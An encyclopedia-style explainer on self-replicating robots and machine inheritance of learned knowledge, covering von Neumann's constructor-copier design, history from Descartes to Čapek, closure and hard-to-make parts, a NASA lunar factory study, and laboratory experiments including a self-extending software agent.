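# Self-Replicating Robots and the Inheritance of Knowledge Between Machine Generations

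## What self-replicating robots are and where the idea came from

A self-replicating robot is a robot, or a set of robots and machines, that can build a working copy of itself from supplied materials or parts. It can copy its knowledge as well as its hardware. For example, a robot that looks after a solar farm in a desert could print the frame and limbs of a second robot from plastic and metal powder and assemble them with motors, a battery and a computer from a crate of parts. It would then copy into the new computer everything it had learned in five years on the site, such as how to walk down a loose slope and which panel clamps jam when sand gets into them. The second robot could start work the same morning without training. When it later built a third, it would pass on that knowledge plus whatever it had learned itself.

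Self-replicating robots that pass knowledge to their descendants are still speculative. Pieces of the idea exist in mathematics, simulation and laboratory machines, but mostly in separate fields with different goals. In evolutionary robotics, the field that breeds robot designs by variation and selection, Nitschke and Eiben wrote in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* (2023) that real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve as of 2022. Almost all the work they surveyed took place in simulation, and most of it evolved the robots' control programs but not their bodies.

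### What passes from parent to successor

A parent is a machine that builds another machine, called its successor. A newborn is a successor that has just been assembled and has not yet learned anything on its own. A lineage is a line of machines, each built by the one before.

The parent builds its successor by following a description, which is a set of stored instructions. It must also copy the description into the successor. Otherwise, the successor might work well on the solar farm, but it could not build anything, and the lineage would end.

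A robot's behavior depends on its controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. A neural network stores what the robot has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A computer can copy these weights exactly, which is the main reason to take the scenario seriously. Building a new body takes materials, energy and hours or days of manufacturing, but copying a skill that took years to learn takes almost no time or energy, at least when the new body matches the old one.

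What the newborn knows then depends on which version of the controller it gets. Under Darwinian inheritance, it receives the parent's original description and nothing the parent learned, so the second robot in the desert has to find out about the clamps for itself. Under Lamarckian inheritance, it also gets what its parent learned. The name comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Lamarckian inheritance in robots takes one extra operation, write-back, which records the learned weights in the description or in another store that successors load from. Without write-back, and with exact copying, every generation starts with the same knowledge the first robot started with, however well the robots learn.

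Little of this applies to human children. They inherit genes, from which a body grows, along with some reflexes and a great capacity to learn. Language, arithmetic and the use of tools take years of teaching and practice, and a baby inherits none of the languages its mother speaks. Even the genes are less detailed than a blueprint. The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), suggested that a gene probably holds "only a few cues for a few alternatives", since it acts inside another human organism and doesn't need to describe everything that will happen there.

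Some designs for robots that reproduce include a childhood. Nitschke and Eiben describe a robotic life cycle, the Triangle of Life, with three stages: construction of the body, infancy, and mature life. During infancy, the robot learns, under supervision, the skills that its environment and tasks demand. Robots that fail to learn them leave the system, and those that succeed may reproduce. Infancy therefore screens out bad machines before they can copy themselves, as well as teaching the new ones. A population whose newborns go straight to work loses both the teaching and the screening, unless its designers replace the screening with another inspection.

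### Factories, exact copies and evolving populations

The phrase "robots building robots" covers several arrangements, and a worry or a hope that fits one of them often does not fit another.

A machine is self-replicating only if what it builds can do the same building. Machines already make nearly every component of other machines, but that alone is not self-replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the subject by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, records an old objection based on this distinction: an automated assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can build an assembly line. A factory in which robots assemble robots would therefore qualify only if it could produce another complete factory.

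In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020) call a machine that does pass a standard-replicator if its copies are all alike. They call it an evo-replicator if its copies can differ from their parents and pass the differences on, because some variants may then leave more copies than others and the population can evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator, in their terms, is a self-copying machine that also manufactures other goods to order. Its appeal is economic, since a buyer pays for one machine, which becomes two, then four, then eight, for as long as the raw materials last.

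Engineers who want maker-replicators generally regard evolution as a hazard and try to design it out. Freitas and Merkle use "replication" for a planned process that yields a duplicate and "reproduction" for one that generates variety, and their survey mostly leaves reproduction aside. They hold that replicators can be made inherently safe but that most artificial reproducers probably cannot. Taylor and Dorin treat the two words as synonyms because the disciplines involved define them in conflicting ways. Unlike the engineers who try to prevent evolution, von Neumann wanted variation. He observed that even a growing crystal makes more of itself, so a useful definition of self-reproduction should require inheritable mutations as well as copying.

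The desert robots do not fit neatly under either of Taylor and Dorin's first two labels. Suppose their designers lock the hardware description, so that every body is identical, but allow write-back. The bodies are then standard-replicators, but each robot learns different things over its working life, and its successors inherit what it learned. If robots with some habits build more successors than robots with others, the population's controllers evolve even though its hardware stays the same.

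The word "self" is also somewhat loose. Taylor and Dorin point out that no machine reproduces alone. A copy always comes from a suitable structure in a suitable environment, and replication becomes trivial if the environment supplies enough. How much the environment supplies therefore matters as much as whether a copy appears. Freitas and Merkle give the example, from participants in a NASA study, of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot, which a careless definition would count as a self-replicator.

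### From watches to robots

The idea of self-replicating machines entered European thought as a joke at the expense of René Descartes, who argued in the first half of the seventeenth century that animals are machines. According to an often repeated story, Queen Christina of Sweden answered him that she had never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. The story is probably apocryphal. Taylor and Dorin searched the literature and wrote to leading historians, but found no source for it earlier than a 1924 text by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. The joke itself goes back to at least 1683, when the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle remarked that a male and a female dog-machine, left side by side, will eventually produce a third little machine, whereas two watches never will.

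Fontenelle thought the absurdity of watches breeding was a reason to doubt that animals are machines. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley did not treat the idea as absurd, and asked readers to imagine a watch that contained moulds, lathes and files and made other watches. He was arguing for the existence of God, since the first watch would still need a designer. His watches made exact copies, and he did not consider what would happen if each watch differed slightly from the last.

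Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied that thought, and within four years Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, had applied it to machinery. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a pseudonymous letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he noted that machines were already "begetting machinery". People remember the letter for its forecast about whether humans or machines would dominate. Butler was more hesitant about reproduction, and not quite consistent. He wrote that humans would always deliver the machines' young, but a few lines later that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. He gave a better argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a character reasons that nobody denies red clover has a reproductive system, even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, so a group of different machines, helped by outside agents,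 might have one too. Modern definitions follow Butler when they allow a set of machines to count as the thing that copies itself.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closer to the full scenario than any other Victorian. Around 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. It describes, as a thought experiment, a device whose brain consists of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turn together, the band between them tightens, so that later the movement of one tends to move the other. The machine thus learns by association, and the tightness of its bands serves the same purpose as the weights in a neural network. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, which would give "hereditary and accumulated instinct". He gave a Darwinian explanation, in which descendants vary by accident and those best suited to their surroundings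 run longest. In a Lamarckian version, the parent would set its offspring's bands to the tightness its own had reached, which is the step the desert robots depend on. The paper was not printed until 1994, so it influenced almost nobody.

In *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of George Eliot's last book (1879), the narrator imagines machines that come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. He says every one of them "would be perfectly educated", by which he means only that it would have the right molecular adjustments. Each machine would be competent because of how it was put together, without schooling or consciousness.

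The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923. Its robots are artificial workers made of a flesh-like material that a factory mixes in vats. An engineer who helps manage the company complains that from a technical point of view "the whole of childhood is a sheer absurdity", because it wastes so much time. The robots have no childhood, but they still need teaching, and the company runs an institute for their psychological training.

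They also cannot reproduce. Robots do most of the work in the factory, but the formula for the living material is kept in a safe, and after the robots have wiped out nearly all of humanity they discover that it is gone. Their bodies will wear out and no new robots will replace them. In the terms above, the formula was a description that the robots did not carry. Nitschke and Eiben similarly argue that Čapek's robots remain factory goods because they contain no blueprint of themselves.

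### From the lecture hall to the survey

Serious theory began with von Neumann, who spoke on automata at a symposium in September 1948 and gave five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The Illinois lectures were poorly recorded, and his colleague Arthur Burks reconstructed the text after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann started from two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time more complicated ones. The second is that a machine tool is always more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines building machines must produce simpler ones each generation. In 1891 an American author, Wilford Hall, had used this second belief to argue that no inventor's machine could produce anything more complex than itself. Von Neumann showed on paper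 that a machine could, using a design that both follows a description and copies it.

Fiction writers took up the idea in the same period. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), military robots left to reproduce by themselves begin to design their own offspring, and his "Autofac" (1955) ends with the seeds of self-reproducing factories flying off into space. In a 1958 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, an inventor releases one self-copying metal crab on an island stocked with scrap, hoping that competition among its descendants will breed a better weapon. It does, and a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth. These stories are not evidence of what engineers can build, but Dneprov's illustrates the difference between an evo-replicator and a standard-replicator, because nobody designed the crab that killed the inventor.

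In 2004 Freitas and Merkle catalogued half a century of proposals and laboratory devices, including small replicators made of Lego, and judged that the technology to create self-replicating hardware already existed. Sixteen years later, Taylor and Dorin were more cautious. They judged that most hardware maker-replicators were still concepts or prototypes, well behind evolving replicators in software, and expected significant progress over several decades. These views are fairly easy to reconcile because the term "self-replicating hardware" covers both a device that snaps together a copy of itself from a few prepared modules and a machine that starts from raw material.

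### Questions the scenario raises

Some of the questions concern development. A robot that starts with its parent's knowledge skips the years its parent spent learning, but that knowledge was learned in the parent's body and surroundings, and it includes the parent's mistakes. Inheriting it also leaves open whether the robot can still learn well and whether anything would prompt it to.

Others concern social life. Human children are born knowing nothing and depend on adults for years, so societies put enormous effort into schools and apprenticeships. Robots built already knowing their work would need little of this, and it is hard to say what would hold their society together instead. Eliot's narrator pictured a parliament of machines with excellent manners and faultless logic. But debate is useful when the members know different things, and robots that all load their knowledge from one shared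 store might have little to tell one another.

Self-replicating robots also raise concerns about control. Taylor and Dorin ask whether natural selection might give machines desires and purposes of their own, as it did animals. Nitschke and Eiben think designers should plan for trouble from the start, and recommend that robots reproduce only at a central "birth clinic" that people could shut down. The robots in the desert reproduce without such a clinic, because each carries the description and the tools.

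## How a machine can build a copy of itself and pass on its plans

The belief that a machine can build only things simpler than itself rests partly on experience with machine tools. Von Neumann's *The general and logical theory of automata* (1951), the printed version of his 1948 lecture, also gives a logical argument for it. A machine that can build another must contain a complete description of it, along with the equipment to interpret the description and do the building. The parent therefore seems to contain everything in the machine it builds, and more.

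Another difficulty is that a machine that copies itself needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on forever. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of a NASA study, lists this among the common objections. For example, a robot with 500 parts might have a description with one line for each part. If the description also had to cover itself line by line, it would have to be 500 lines longer than itself.

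Von Neumann solved this with a description that lists the machine's 500 parts, including an empty slot for the description, but not the description itself. A separate device then copies the description and puts the copy in the successor's slot.

### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where parts float in unlimited numbers. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the instructions specify, and either throws it back or joins it to the parts already in place.

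The constructor, A, builds any machine X from a description, d_X. Doubrovinski (2026) writes this as (A, d_X) → X in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who showed that one fixed computing machine can do the work of any other, even a larger one, if given a description of that machine. Likewise, A never changes, and a more complicated X only needs a longer d_X.

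So a constructor can build something bigger than itself, but it still can't make a copy that can reproduce. If constructor A is given its own description, it builds another A without a description, and that copy can build nothing. The missing description accounts for all of the loss of complexity that the argument predicted.

The copier, B, takes any description and makes an identical one: (B, d_X) → d_X. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical tape. B doesn't interpret what it copies, so it can be much simpler than the machine the tape describes.

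The controller, C, runs the other two in order. It has A build X, then has B copy d_X, inserts the copy into X, and releases X as an independent machine. Call the three together D. Then (D, d_X) → (X, d_X), for any X. Now let X be D itself:

(D, d_D) → (D, d_D)

The parent survives, so there are now two such pairs where there was one, and each can repeat the process.

This process is not circular, because D exists before d_D and adding d_D does not alter D, so the description never has to include itself. Programmers use a similar method to write programs that print their own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace both methods to a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can work with its own text.

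The lecture only outlined the construction. Von Neumann later moved it into a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbors. Each cell had 29 possible states, and a "machine" was a pattern of cells. He could reason exactly about this grid, but it has no friction, wear or shortage of parts.

A machine needs more than computing power to copy itself. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) designed a cellular automaton that can run any computation and proved that it cannot support nontrivial self-replication. Its computing elements mark the cells they visit and halt when they enter cells that another element has marked, so they cannot pass information to one another. A pattern in this automaton could calculate its own description but could not use the result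 to build a working copy.

### Why the machine uses its description twice

In each cycle, the constructor follows the description to build a successor, and the copier duplicates the description. Without its own copy, the successor could not reproduce, while copying alone would produce more descriptions but no machines.

Living cells also use their plans in two ways. They interpret DNA to make proteins, and they copy it, without interpreting it, for the daughter cell. Cotler and colleagues point out that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone discovered the structure of DNA. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's complaint that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had missed the distinction in 1944, taking chromosomes to be both the architect's plan and the builder's craft when they hold only the plan.

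Because the copier duplicates any description regardless of its content, a successor can be more complicated than its parent. If the description also includes a device F that the parent lacks, such as a better gripper, the parent builds D plus F. It also passes on the longer description, so every later generation has F as well. According to Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* (1999), von Neumann regarded the copier as the feature that made this growth in complexity possible.

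The layout also limits the harm a change can do. A change to the part of the description that covers F alters the gripper but leaves the successor able to reproduce, whereas a change to the part that covers D usually ends the lineage.

Von Neumann concluded that a machine must exceed a minimum level of complication to build machines as complicated as itself or more so. Machines below that level can build only simpler ones. He never worked out what the level is, and Zhang and colleagues note that he had no precise definition of complication.

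### What happens to a lesson

The construction alone gives a learning robot Darwinian inheritance. The parent builds its successor's body and controller afresh from the description, so the successor inherits only what the description contains.

Suppose the desert robots leave the factory set to grip panel clamps with a force of 40 newtons. The setting is stored in the controller and in the part of the description that covers F. One robot finds that 40 newtons cracks old clamps and that 25 works better, so its controller now holds 25, but its description still holds 40. When it builds a successor, the constructor reads 40 and the copier correctly copies 40, so the successor starts cracking old clamps, and so will its own successor.

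The robot can fix this by write-back, replacing 40 with 25 in the description before it starts to build. Both uses of the description then carry the lesson. There are also halfway cases. The parent might put 25 directly into the finished successor's controller and leave the description alone, or it might correct the description after the constructor has read it but before the copier has. If the later robots learn nothing about clamps and make no corrections of their own, the results are:

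| What the parent does with the lesson | Successor's grip | Grip of the successor's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in its own controller | 40 | 40 |
| Puts it in the successor's controller only | 25 | 40 |
| Writes it back before building | 25 | 25 |
| Writes it back after building, before copying | 40 | 25 |

An inspector could miss the problem in the second row, because the successor works perfectly on its first day and the loss appears only a generation later. The lesson would last only as long as every robot repeated the handover.

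The rule also keeps a robot from passing on damage or bad habits. A robot with a bent finger, for example, builds successors with straight ones. Write-back gives up some of this protection because it can record a bad habit as easily as a good grip. Von Neumann's design has no mechanism for write-back. Researchers have tried it, mostly in simulated robots, and those experiments belong with the methods for transferring learned knowledge.

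### Building from inspection

A machine could also build its successor by examining itself instead of reading a stored description. Von Neumann considered this possibility, and in the second half of the 1970s Richard Laing worked out theoretical designs in which a machine is a string of simple components.

Freitas and Merkle set out one version. The original machine contains a general-purpose constructor, a small special-purpose constructor and a destroyer. Copying then goes as follows:

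1. The special-purpose constructor builds a temporary crew, which includes an analyzer and a constructor of its own.
2. The analyzer works its way along the original and identifies each component.
3. The crew uses these findings to build a device that puts out a description of the original.
4. The destroyers clear away the device and the crew.
5. The original's general-purpose constructor builds the copy from the new description, and the destroyer then removes the description.

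A description exists only while the machine is reproducing, and it records the parent as it is at that moment. Laing noted that any characteristics the parent had acquired would therefore appear in the offspring. A desert robot that worked this way would pass on both the 25-newton grip and the bent finger without any write-back.

Inspection gets harder as machines get more complicated. The inspector has to reach every component, recognize it and measure how it is positioned relative to the others, in three dimensions and inside closed housings. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought inspection might be practical where each subassembly carried a part number, but could not see how sensors would reach the internal structure of a machine assembled from moles of molecular parts.

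A machine that copies itself by self-inspection must also stay unchanged throughout the inspection, while a machine that uses a stored description needs only the description to stay unchanged. Von Neumann preferred descriptions because they are "quasi-quiescent", meaning that they do not change when something reads them, whereas a working machine reacts to examination.

At least one hardware experiment has demonstrated replication by self-inspection. Freitas and Merkle report that Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a Lego-based transistor circuit that directs its own replication without stored assembly instructions. The circuit receives observations of its own layout and uses them to drive a robotic system that assembles a replica. The robotic system is not copied, so the experiment demonstrates inspection of a small circuit, not the reproduction of a robot.

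These difficulties mostly concern the body. A machine can easily inspect its controller's weights if it pauses learning while it does so. Taylor similarly points out that copying a tape is a form of self-inspection, and an easy one because a tape is a single line. Write-back can therefore be understood as self-inspection of the controller alone, with the body still built from a stored description.

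Combining a stored description with self-inspection looks more practical than using either method alone. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* recommends a stored program as the central strategy for physical machines, but suggests that they also inspect themselves and note any differences from the stored description. A robot could then choose which version to use when repairing itself or building a copy. The comparison would show that the finger and the grip had both changed, but a person or a test would still be needed to determine which change was an improvement.

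Self-inspection also makes it easier for a lineage to evolve. Peter Silcox, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, warned that random damage might disable the subsystem that prevents evolution, and that every descendant would then lack it. Freitas and Merkle infer that designers should spread replication controls across many sites, so that a machine that loses them does not work at all.

### Reproducing or merely being copied

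What separates a machine that reproduces from an object that its surroundings copy? A photocopier makes copies of a sheet of paper, which does none of the work itself. Cotler and colleagues give the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

Doubrovinski's answer, published in November 2026, is to interfere with the object and see what its offspring inherit. The setting is again cellular automata. An object counts as a self-reproducer if it can be divided into a part called the code and a part called the machine, and it meets four conditions:

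- **Proliferation:** the number of separate copies grows without limit.
- **Heritability:** for at least half of all possible changes to the code, the offspring reveals what the change was. For at least half of all possible changes to the machine, the offspring carries almost no information about the change.
- **Decodability:** the code determines the machine. Formally, K(m | φ, A, γ) ≤ c, which means that a program of at most c bits can work out the machine m from the code γ, given the automaton's rule φ and the region A that the object occupies.
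- **Agency:** with the machine removed, the code stops proliferating.

The agency condition excludes cases like the photocopier, where something other than the object does the copying. In one automaton, the parity rule, every pattern multiplies, however simple or complicated. If whatever might count as a pattern's machine is removed, the rest still multiplies, so the rule of that world is doing the copying. Doubrovinski proved that the definition excludes every object in the parity-rule world. It also excludes every object in an "infection" world, where active cells activate their neighbors and form a spreading blob that never separates into distinct copies.

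A further proof shows that observation alone cannot determine how offspring inherit their machine. An object with the tape 1011 and the machine 101 could reproduce under either of two laws. Under the first, each offspring's machine comes from the first three digits of the tape, and under the second it is a copy of the parent's machine. Without intervention, both laws produce identical family trees, so no analysis of the trees can tell the laws apart. Changing the parent's machine to 111 distinguishes them, because the offspring then have 101 under the first law and 111 under the second.

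The same test works on robots. An experimenter alters a few weights in a parent's controller and checks whether the change appears in its successor. Without write-back it doesn't, so the controller is part of the machine, whereas with write-back it does, because the trained controller has become part of the code. Laing's machines are harder to classify, because any change that leaves the parent able to build can reach its offspring.

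Doubrovinski has not proved that the definition includes von Neumann's own machine, the case it is meant to capture. The paper shows that it would if three hypotheses hold: the machine makes exact, separate copies forever; changes to its tape and body are inherited or not as required; and the tape does nothing by itself. Von Neumann never specified every cell of his design, so someone must first choose a complete version. The hardest step is probably proving that generations of offspring never collide as they fill the grid. Simulation cannot prove this because it covers only finitely many generations. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, proposed the definition and wrote these proofs at Doubrovinski's request.

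### A software machine that inherits new tools

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) applies von Neumann's construction to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Dalek exists only as software. Its parts are small programs that exchange messages, and its description is a text file containing every part's source code. It has a constructor, a copier and a controller. In place of von Neumann's F, it has an author, which consists of a language model that writes new parts and a compiler that tests them.

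Dalek also has a registry, which lists the parts that successors should receive. The running program can therefore differ from the description, as the desert robot's controller differed from its description. A new part reaches later generations only once it is in the registry, so registration serves as write-back.

In the main experiment, Xie asked a Dalek to write "hello" into a file called notes.txt and read it back. The Dalek had no tool for handling files, so the language model wrote one, which passed the compiler's tests on the third attempt. The constructor installed the tool, the registry recorded it, and the Dalek used it to finish the task, all in about 90 seconds. Xie then had the Dalek produce a successor. The successor had a byte-for-byte identical copy of the tool, but it did not have notes.txt, and trying to read that file gave an error. Its history was also empty, so it had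 no record of how or why its parent had acquired the tool.

The model can complete a task without adding what it learned to the description, as happened in an earlier run. The model wrote the file while testing code in the compiler. The only part it installed, which it never used, had that specific task built in, so the Dalek gained no general ability to pass on. Xie corrected this by changing the model's instructions, which are also part of the description.

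Machines pass on mistakes in the same way. In another experiment, the language model wrote a part that was supposed to restart neighboring machines when they failed, but got the form of one command wrong. The successors inherited the part, and when Xie killed their parent, the successor that should have restarted it detected the failure but could not act. After Xie supplied a diagnosis, that successor's own model wrote a working replacement.

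The parent builds only the part of its successor that contains the constructor, the copier and the controller, then gives it the description and starts it. The successor then assembles the rest of itself, and this first job tests its constructor.

Each experiment was run only once, and people supplied the tasks and decided what was worth keeping. The language model runs on an outside service. A successor inherits the instructions for calling the model but not its weights, so most of a Dalek's abilities are not in its description. The host computer supplies the processor, storage and network, and every part of a Dalek is text, so building a part only requires writing it to a file.

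## How much of a robot a robot can make, and how fast

A robot needs motors, wiring and a battery to build its successor, so it can't reproduce just by writing to a file. It has to get any parts it can't make from somewhere else. Closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and information for its copy that a machine can supply itself. A robot with full closure could start from rock and sunlight, while one that only inserts a fuse into an otherwise finished copy has almost no closure.

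### Parts, materials, energy and information

NASA's study of a lunar factory, published as *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), treats closure as a question about a whole manufacturing system: can it provide itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that it uses? Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same study, break this down:

- **Parts:** if someone took the machine apart completely, could it make every piece?
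- **Materials:** can it process matter in all the ways that building a copy requires?
- **Energy:** can it generate enough power, in the right form, to do the work?
- **Information:** can it direct every step without instructions from outside?

The desert robot does well on energy and information because it can draw electricity from the solar farm and carries its own description and controller. But its closure in parts and materials is low because it needs an outside supply of all its raw materials and the parts that are hardest to make.

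Speed and quantity matter too. A robot that winds only one motor a month needs a year to equip a successor with twelve.

Full closure also covers tools. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory must make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. The tools have components of their own, which need further tools, so the list might never end. Freitas and Zachary give the condition under which it does. Suppose a robot has 500 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds that are not yet on the list. The full list then has

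500 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = 500 / (1 − r)

kinds of part, as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, the list stops at 1,000, and if r is 0.9, it stops at 5,000. If r is 1 or more, it never stops.

The list can end, because the world's existing industrial machines, run by people, make all the new ones. Nobody knew in 1981 how small a self-sufficient collection of machines could be, and the later designs described below still rely on the rest of the economy for the parts that are hardest to make.

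### The parts that are hard to make

Engineers use the term "vitamins" for parts that a replicating machine can't make and must be given. Like vitamins in food, they make up little of the total weight but are essential. Freitas and Zachary cite earlier studies of manufacturing in space that put achievable closure at 90–96%. The rest was mostly light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

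A computer chip weighs a few grams, but making one takes extremely pure silicon, a nearly dust-free room and machines that draw lines thousands of times finer than a 3D printer can. Those machines contain lenses, lasers and chips of their own, so adding one chip to the list of parts a robot must make adds a huge number of other parts.

Most sensors are also hard for a robot to make. A camera, for example, needs a light-sensitive chip as well as a lens. A robot that could make its own frame, gears and screws would still need motors to move, and a motor may need insulated copper wire, accurate bearings, a core of thin, insulated steel sheets, and strong permanent magnets. Making those magnets takes rare-earth metals and a large coil that can briefly carry a very heavy current to magnetize them.

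RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project that began in 2005, shows how far printing is from closure. People often call the printer self-replicating because it makes many of its own plastic parts, but its motors, electronics, metal rods and the plastic it prints with come from suppliers. A person then has to assemble everything, which takes more than nine hours of careful work.

Even the plastic parts can be slow to print or too large to print whole. Freitas and Merkle found that one 499 kg commercial printer would take about a month to print its own volume in plastic. Another printer was larger in every dimension than the biggest object it could print, so it would have had to print its casing in pieces.

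Robots could make much more of themselves if they could print their electronics. In December 2000, Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected to demonstrate a very simple printed processor within 18 months. Researchers had printed working transistors by 2002. The experimental robots of 2026 described below still use bought microcontrollers and motors.

### A factory on the Moon

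The 1980 NASA study is still one of the most detailed attempts to design a machine with nearly full closure. The plan was to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and mining robots would dig up more soil around it. A chemical plant would extract the useful elements with acid. Other sections would cast and cut parts, make electronics and assemble new machines, all under a roof of solar cells.

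After a year of setup, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components every year, using about 1.7 megawatts. The designers couldn't make it much smaller because some of the equipment doesn't shrink well. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and the design needs two. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a description of the whole factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. The factory is only a design, and they called its numbers crude estimates.

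They also worked out how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element n, the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machinery is

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

where O_n is the element's share of the machinery, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they set at 0.93. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the machinery but only 0.1% of the soil. The factory then needs 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.001), or about 11 kg of soil, for each kilogram of machinery. If it processes only 2 kg, it gets about 19% of what it needs, and the rest has to come from Earth. The same soil can supply all the elements, so the one that is hardest to get determines the total.

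To reach full closure, a machine that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. A simplified lunar design with 18 elements would need 45 kg. Either design could pass 90% closure with only 2–14 kg. A 100-ton copy of the simplified factory would take 4,500 tons of soil at full closure, but at most 1,400 tons at 90%. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

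This calculation covers only chemical elements. A factory could extract all the silicon it needed and still be unable to make a chip, so the design's true closure depends heavily on an electronics plant that nobody has built at that scale.

### What laboratories have built

Laboratories have mostly worked on one half of the problem at a time. Some have built robots that assemble copies of themselves from finished modules. Others have automated the design and manufacture of new robot bodies, but those bodies can't build anything.

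The NASA team proposed a demonstration of assembly alone. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, a robot would take about two dozen finished subassemblies from marked bins and bolt together a second robot in less than an hour. It would then copy its software onto a diskette, insert it into the new robot and press the start button. This is von Neumann's cycle of building a machine and then copying its description. The second robot would then have to build a third, which the team called the fertility test. The team thought the project would take five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars.

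Students at Johns Hopkins University tried the assembly step in 2002 with small Lego robots. Each robot pushed together a copy of itself from three to five ready-made pieces, such as a controller and a set of wheels, in an arena one metre square. According to Freitas and Merkle, the students drove the robots by remote control so they could concentrate on the mechanics.

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of modular cubes that autonomously built copies of themselves from more cubes. People manufactured the cubes, including everything that made them work. A later team that includes one of the cube project's researchers classes this and similar hardware as working only in structured surroundings with some built-in support.

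That later team worked without such surroundings but again relied on a human driver. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a module made of two triangular segments, with two motorized joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". A person watched the parent and steered it with three commands (step forward, turn left and turn right) until spare modules snapped onto it one by one. The spare modules then folded from flat shapes into a second body, and a preprogrammed movement pulled the two robots apart.

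The team reported one success with each body type. They judged by eye whether the magnets had connected, and they haven't tested whether an offspring can produce another robot. They describe no transfer of software from parent to offspring. Each spare module already had its own microcontroller, and the person at the laptop made the decisions. The parent only moved around, collected modules and released them, so its closure was very low in information as well as in parts.

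Work on automated manufacture began with robot bodies designed by a computer. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack started with simulated bars, motors and artificial neurons, joined them at random, and kept the combinations that moved fastest. After many generations, a $50,000 3D printer made the fastest bodies in plastic. People supplied the motors, power and electronics and helped assemble the robots, which then crawled much as they had in simulation, though usually not as well. Freitas and Merkle don't count this as self-replication because the crawling robots could do less than the system that produced them. Lipson and Pollack said they were a long way from a printer that could print another printer.

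In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot to assemble other robots. Their "mother robot", often associated with the University of Cambridge, was an arm that glued ready-made modules, some with motors, into small robots. It tested how well each one moved and used the results to choose the next designs. People supplied the arm and the modules, and the "children" it built could not build anything themselves.

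Building and testing every candidate is slow, so most researchers still evolve their designs in simulation. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots that handle objects, with up to five limbs and 25 joints. The software turned each design into a printable blueprint, with cavities for the motors and channels for screws and cables. It rejected any body that the bought motors did not fit into, so the choice of motors limited which bodies could evolve.

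The team printed the best designs in plastic, screwed in the motors and loaded controllers trained only in simulation. One robot turned unfamiliar objects almost twice as fast as the best earlier robot with an evolved design. Another picked up objects in about eight out of ten attempts. The robots could do useful work as soon as people assembled them, but they were bolted in place, and nobody tried to make them build another robot.

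The longest lineage came from living cells. The University of Vermont announced in 2021 that "xenobots", small clumps of frog cells that swim in a dish, could gather loose cells into new clumps, which grew into more xenobots. The researchers supplied the loose cells and assembled the first parents by hand. Parents left in their natural spherical shape produced offspring, but the lineage then usually died out. A computer search through billions of simulated shapes suggested a Pac-Man shape, and parents with that shape produced lineages that reached great-great-grandchildren.

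Xenobots avoid the vitamin problem because each loose cell is already a working machine with its own energy supply and genome. They show that a moving body can replicate by gathering parts, but not that it can make the parts, and none of the robots above made a motor or a chip either.

### Robots in robot factories

For decades, companies have been announcing that robots will make robots. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned a plant where robots would build other robots with almost no human intervention. Freitas and Zachary reported that the plant would still have 100 supervisory staff. Several Chinese companies made similar announcements about humanoid robots in 2026.

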